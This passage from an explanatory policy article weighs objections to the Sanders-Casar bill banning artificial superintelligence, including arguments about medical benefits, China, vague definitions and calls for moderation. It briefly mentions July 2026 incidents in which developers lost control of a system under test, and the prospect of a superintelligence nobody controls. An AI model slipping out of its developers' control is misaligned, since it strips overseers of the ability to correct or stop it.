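The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called Sanders and Casar's bill "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and that many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He wanted safety research to proceed alongside development.

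Casar answers the point about medicine by saying that the bill would not pause all AI. That defends the Statement better than it defends his own bill. The Statement would leave today's systems alone, while the bill's pause and precursor clause would probably cover some of the models most useful to medical researchers. However, the word "speculative" became harder to use after the incidents of July 2026, which showed that developers can lose control of a system they are testing, though not that extinction is likely.

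Castro also argued that China would not stop just because the United States did, so a ban would give Beijing the lead without removing the danger. Casar's reply to tech companies that object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement was that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good answer to a company that wants to regulate itself, but it doesn't address Castro's argument about China.

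Sanders's answer is a treaty, which the bill would require the new department to pursue. Supporters can also cite Mark Beall's point that winning the race would not protect anyone from a superintelligence nobody controls. Trump's claim that America leads China "by a lot" helps them too, because a country with a large lead has more time to negotiate. But if China refused to sign, the United States would have to give up either its lead or the ban, and the sponsors have not convincingly explained how they would choose.

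Other critics say the bill's definition of superintelligence is too vague or too broad. A citizen's petition, Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, concedes that the definition is contested and paraphrases the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

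Yampolskiy is right that a law can work without a perfect definition, but the bill carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids. His reply also doesn't address the complaint that the bill is too broad. Experts could interpret the precursor clause correctly and still conclude that it bans models already in use. Both problems are less fundamental than the problem of China because Congress could fix them by narrowing the text.

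Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that endorsed the Declaration, has a different complaint. He said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. He still favored government action on AI, having called three weeks earlier for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi to end the race. Sanders responds to calls for moderation by arguing that if company leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced.

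Milder proposals have attracted more Republicans than the ban has, but none had passed by mid-September, when Roll Call found that no AI safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. The House did pass an AI-related bill that week, but it concerned the electricity costs of data centers.
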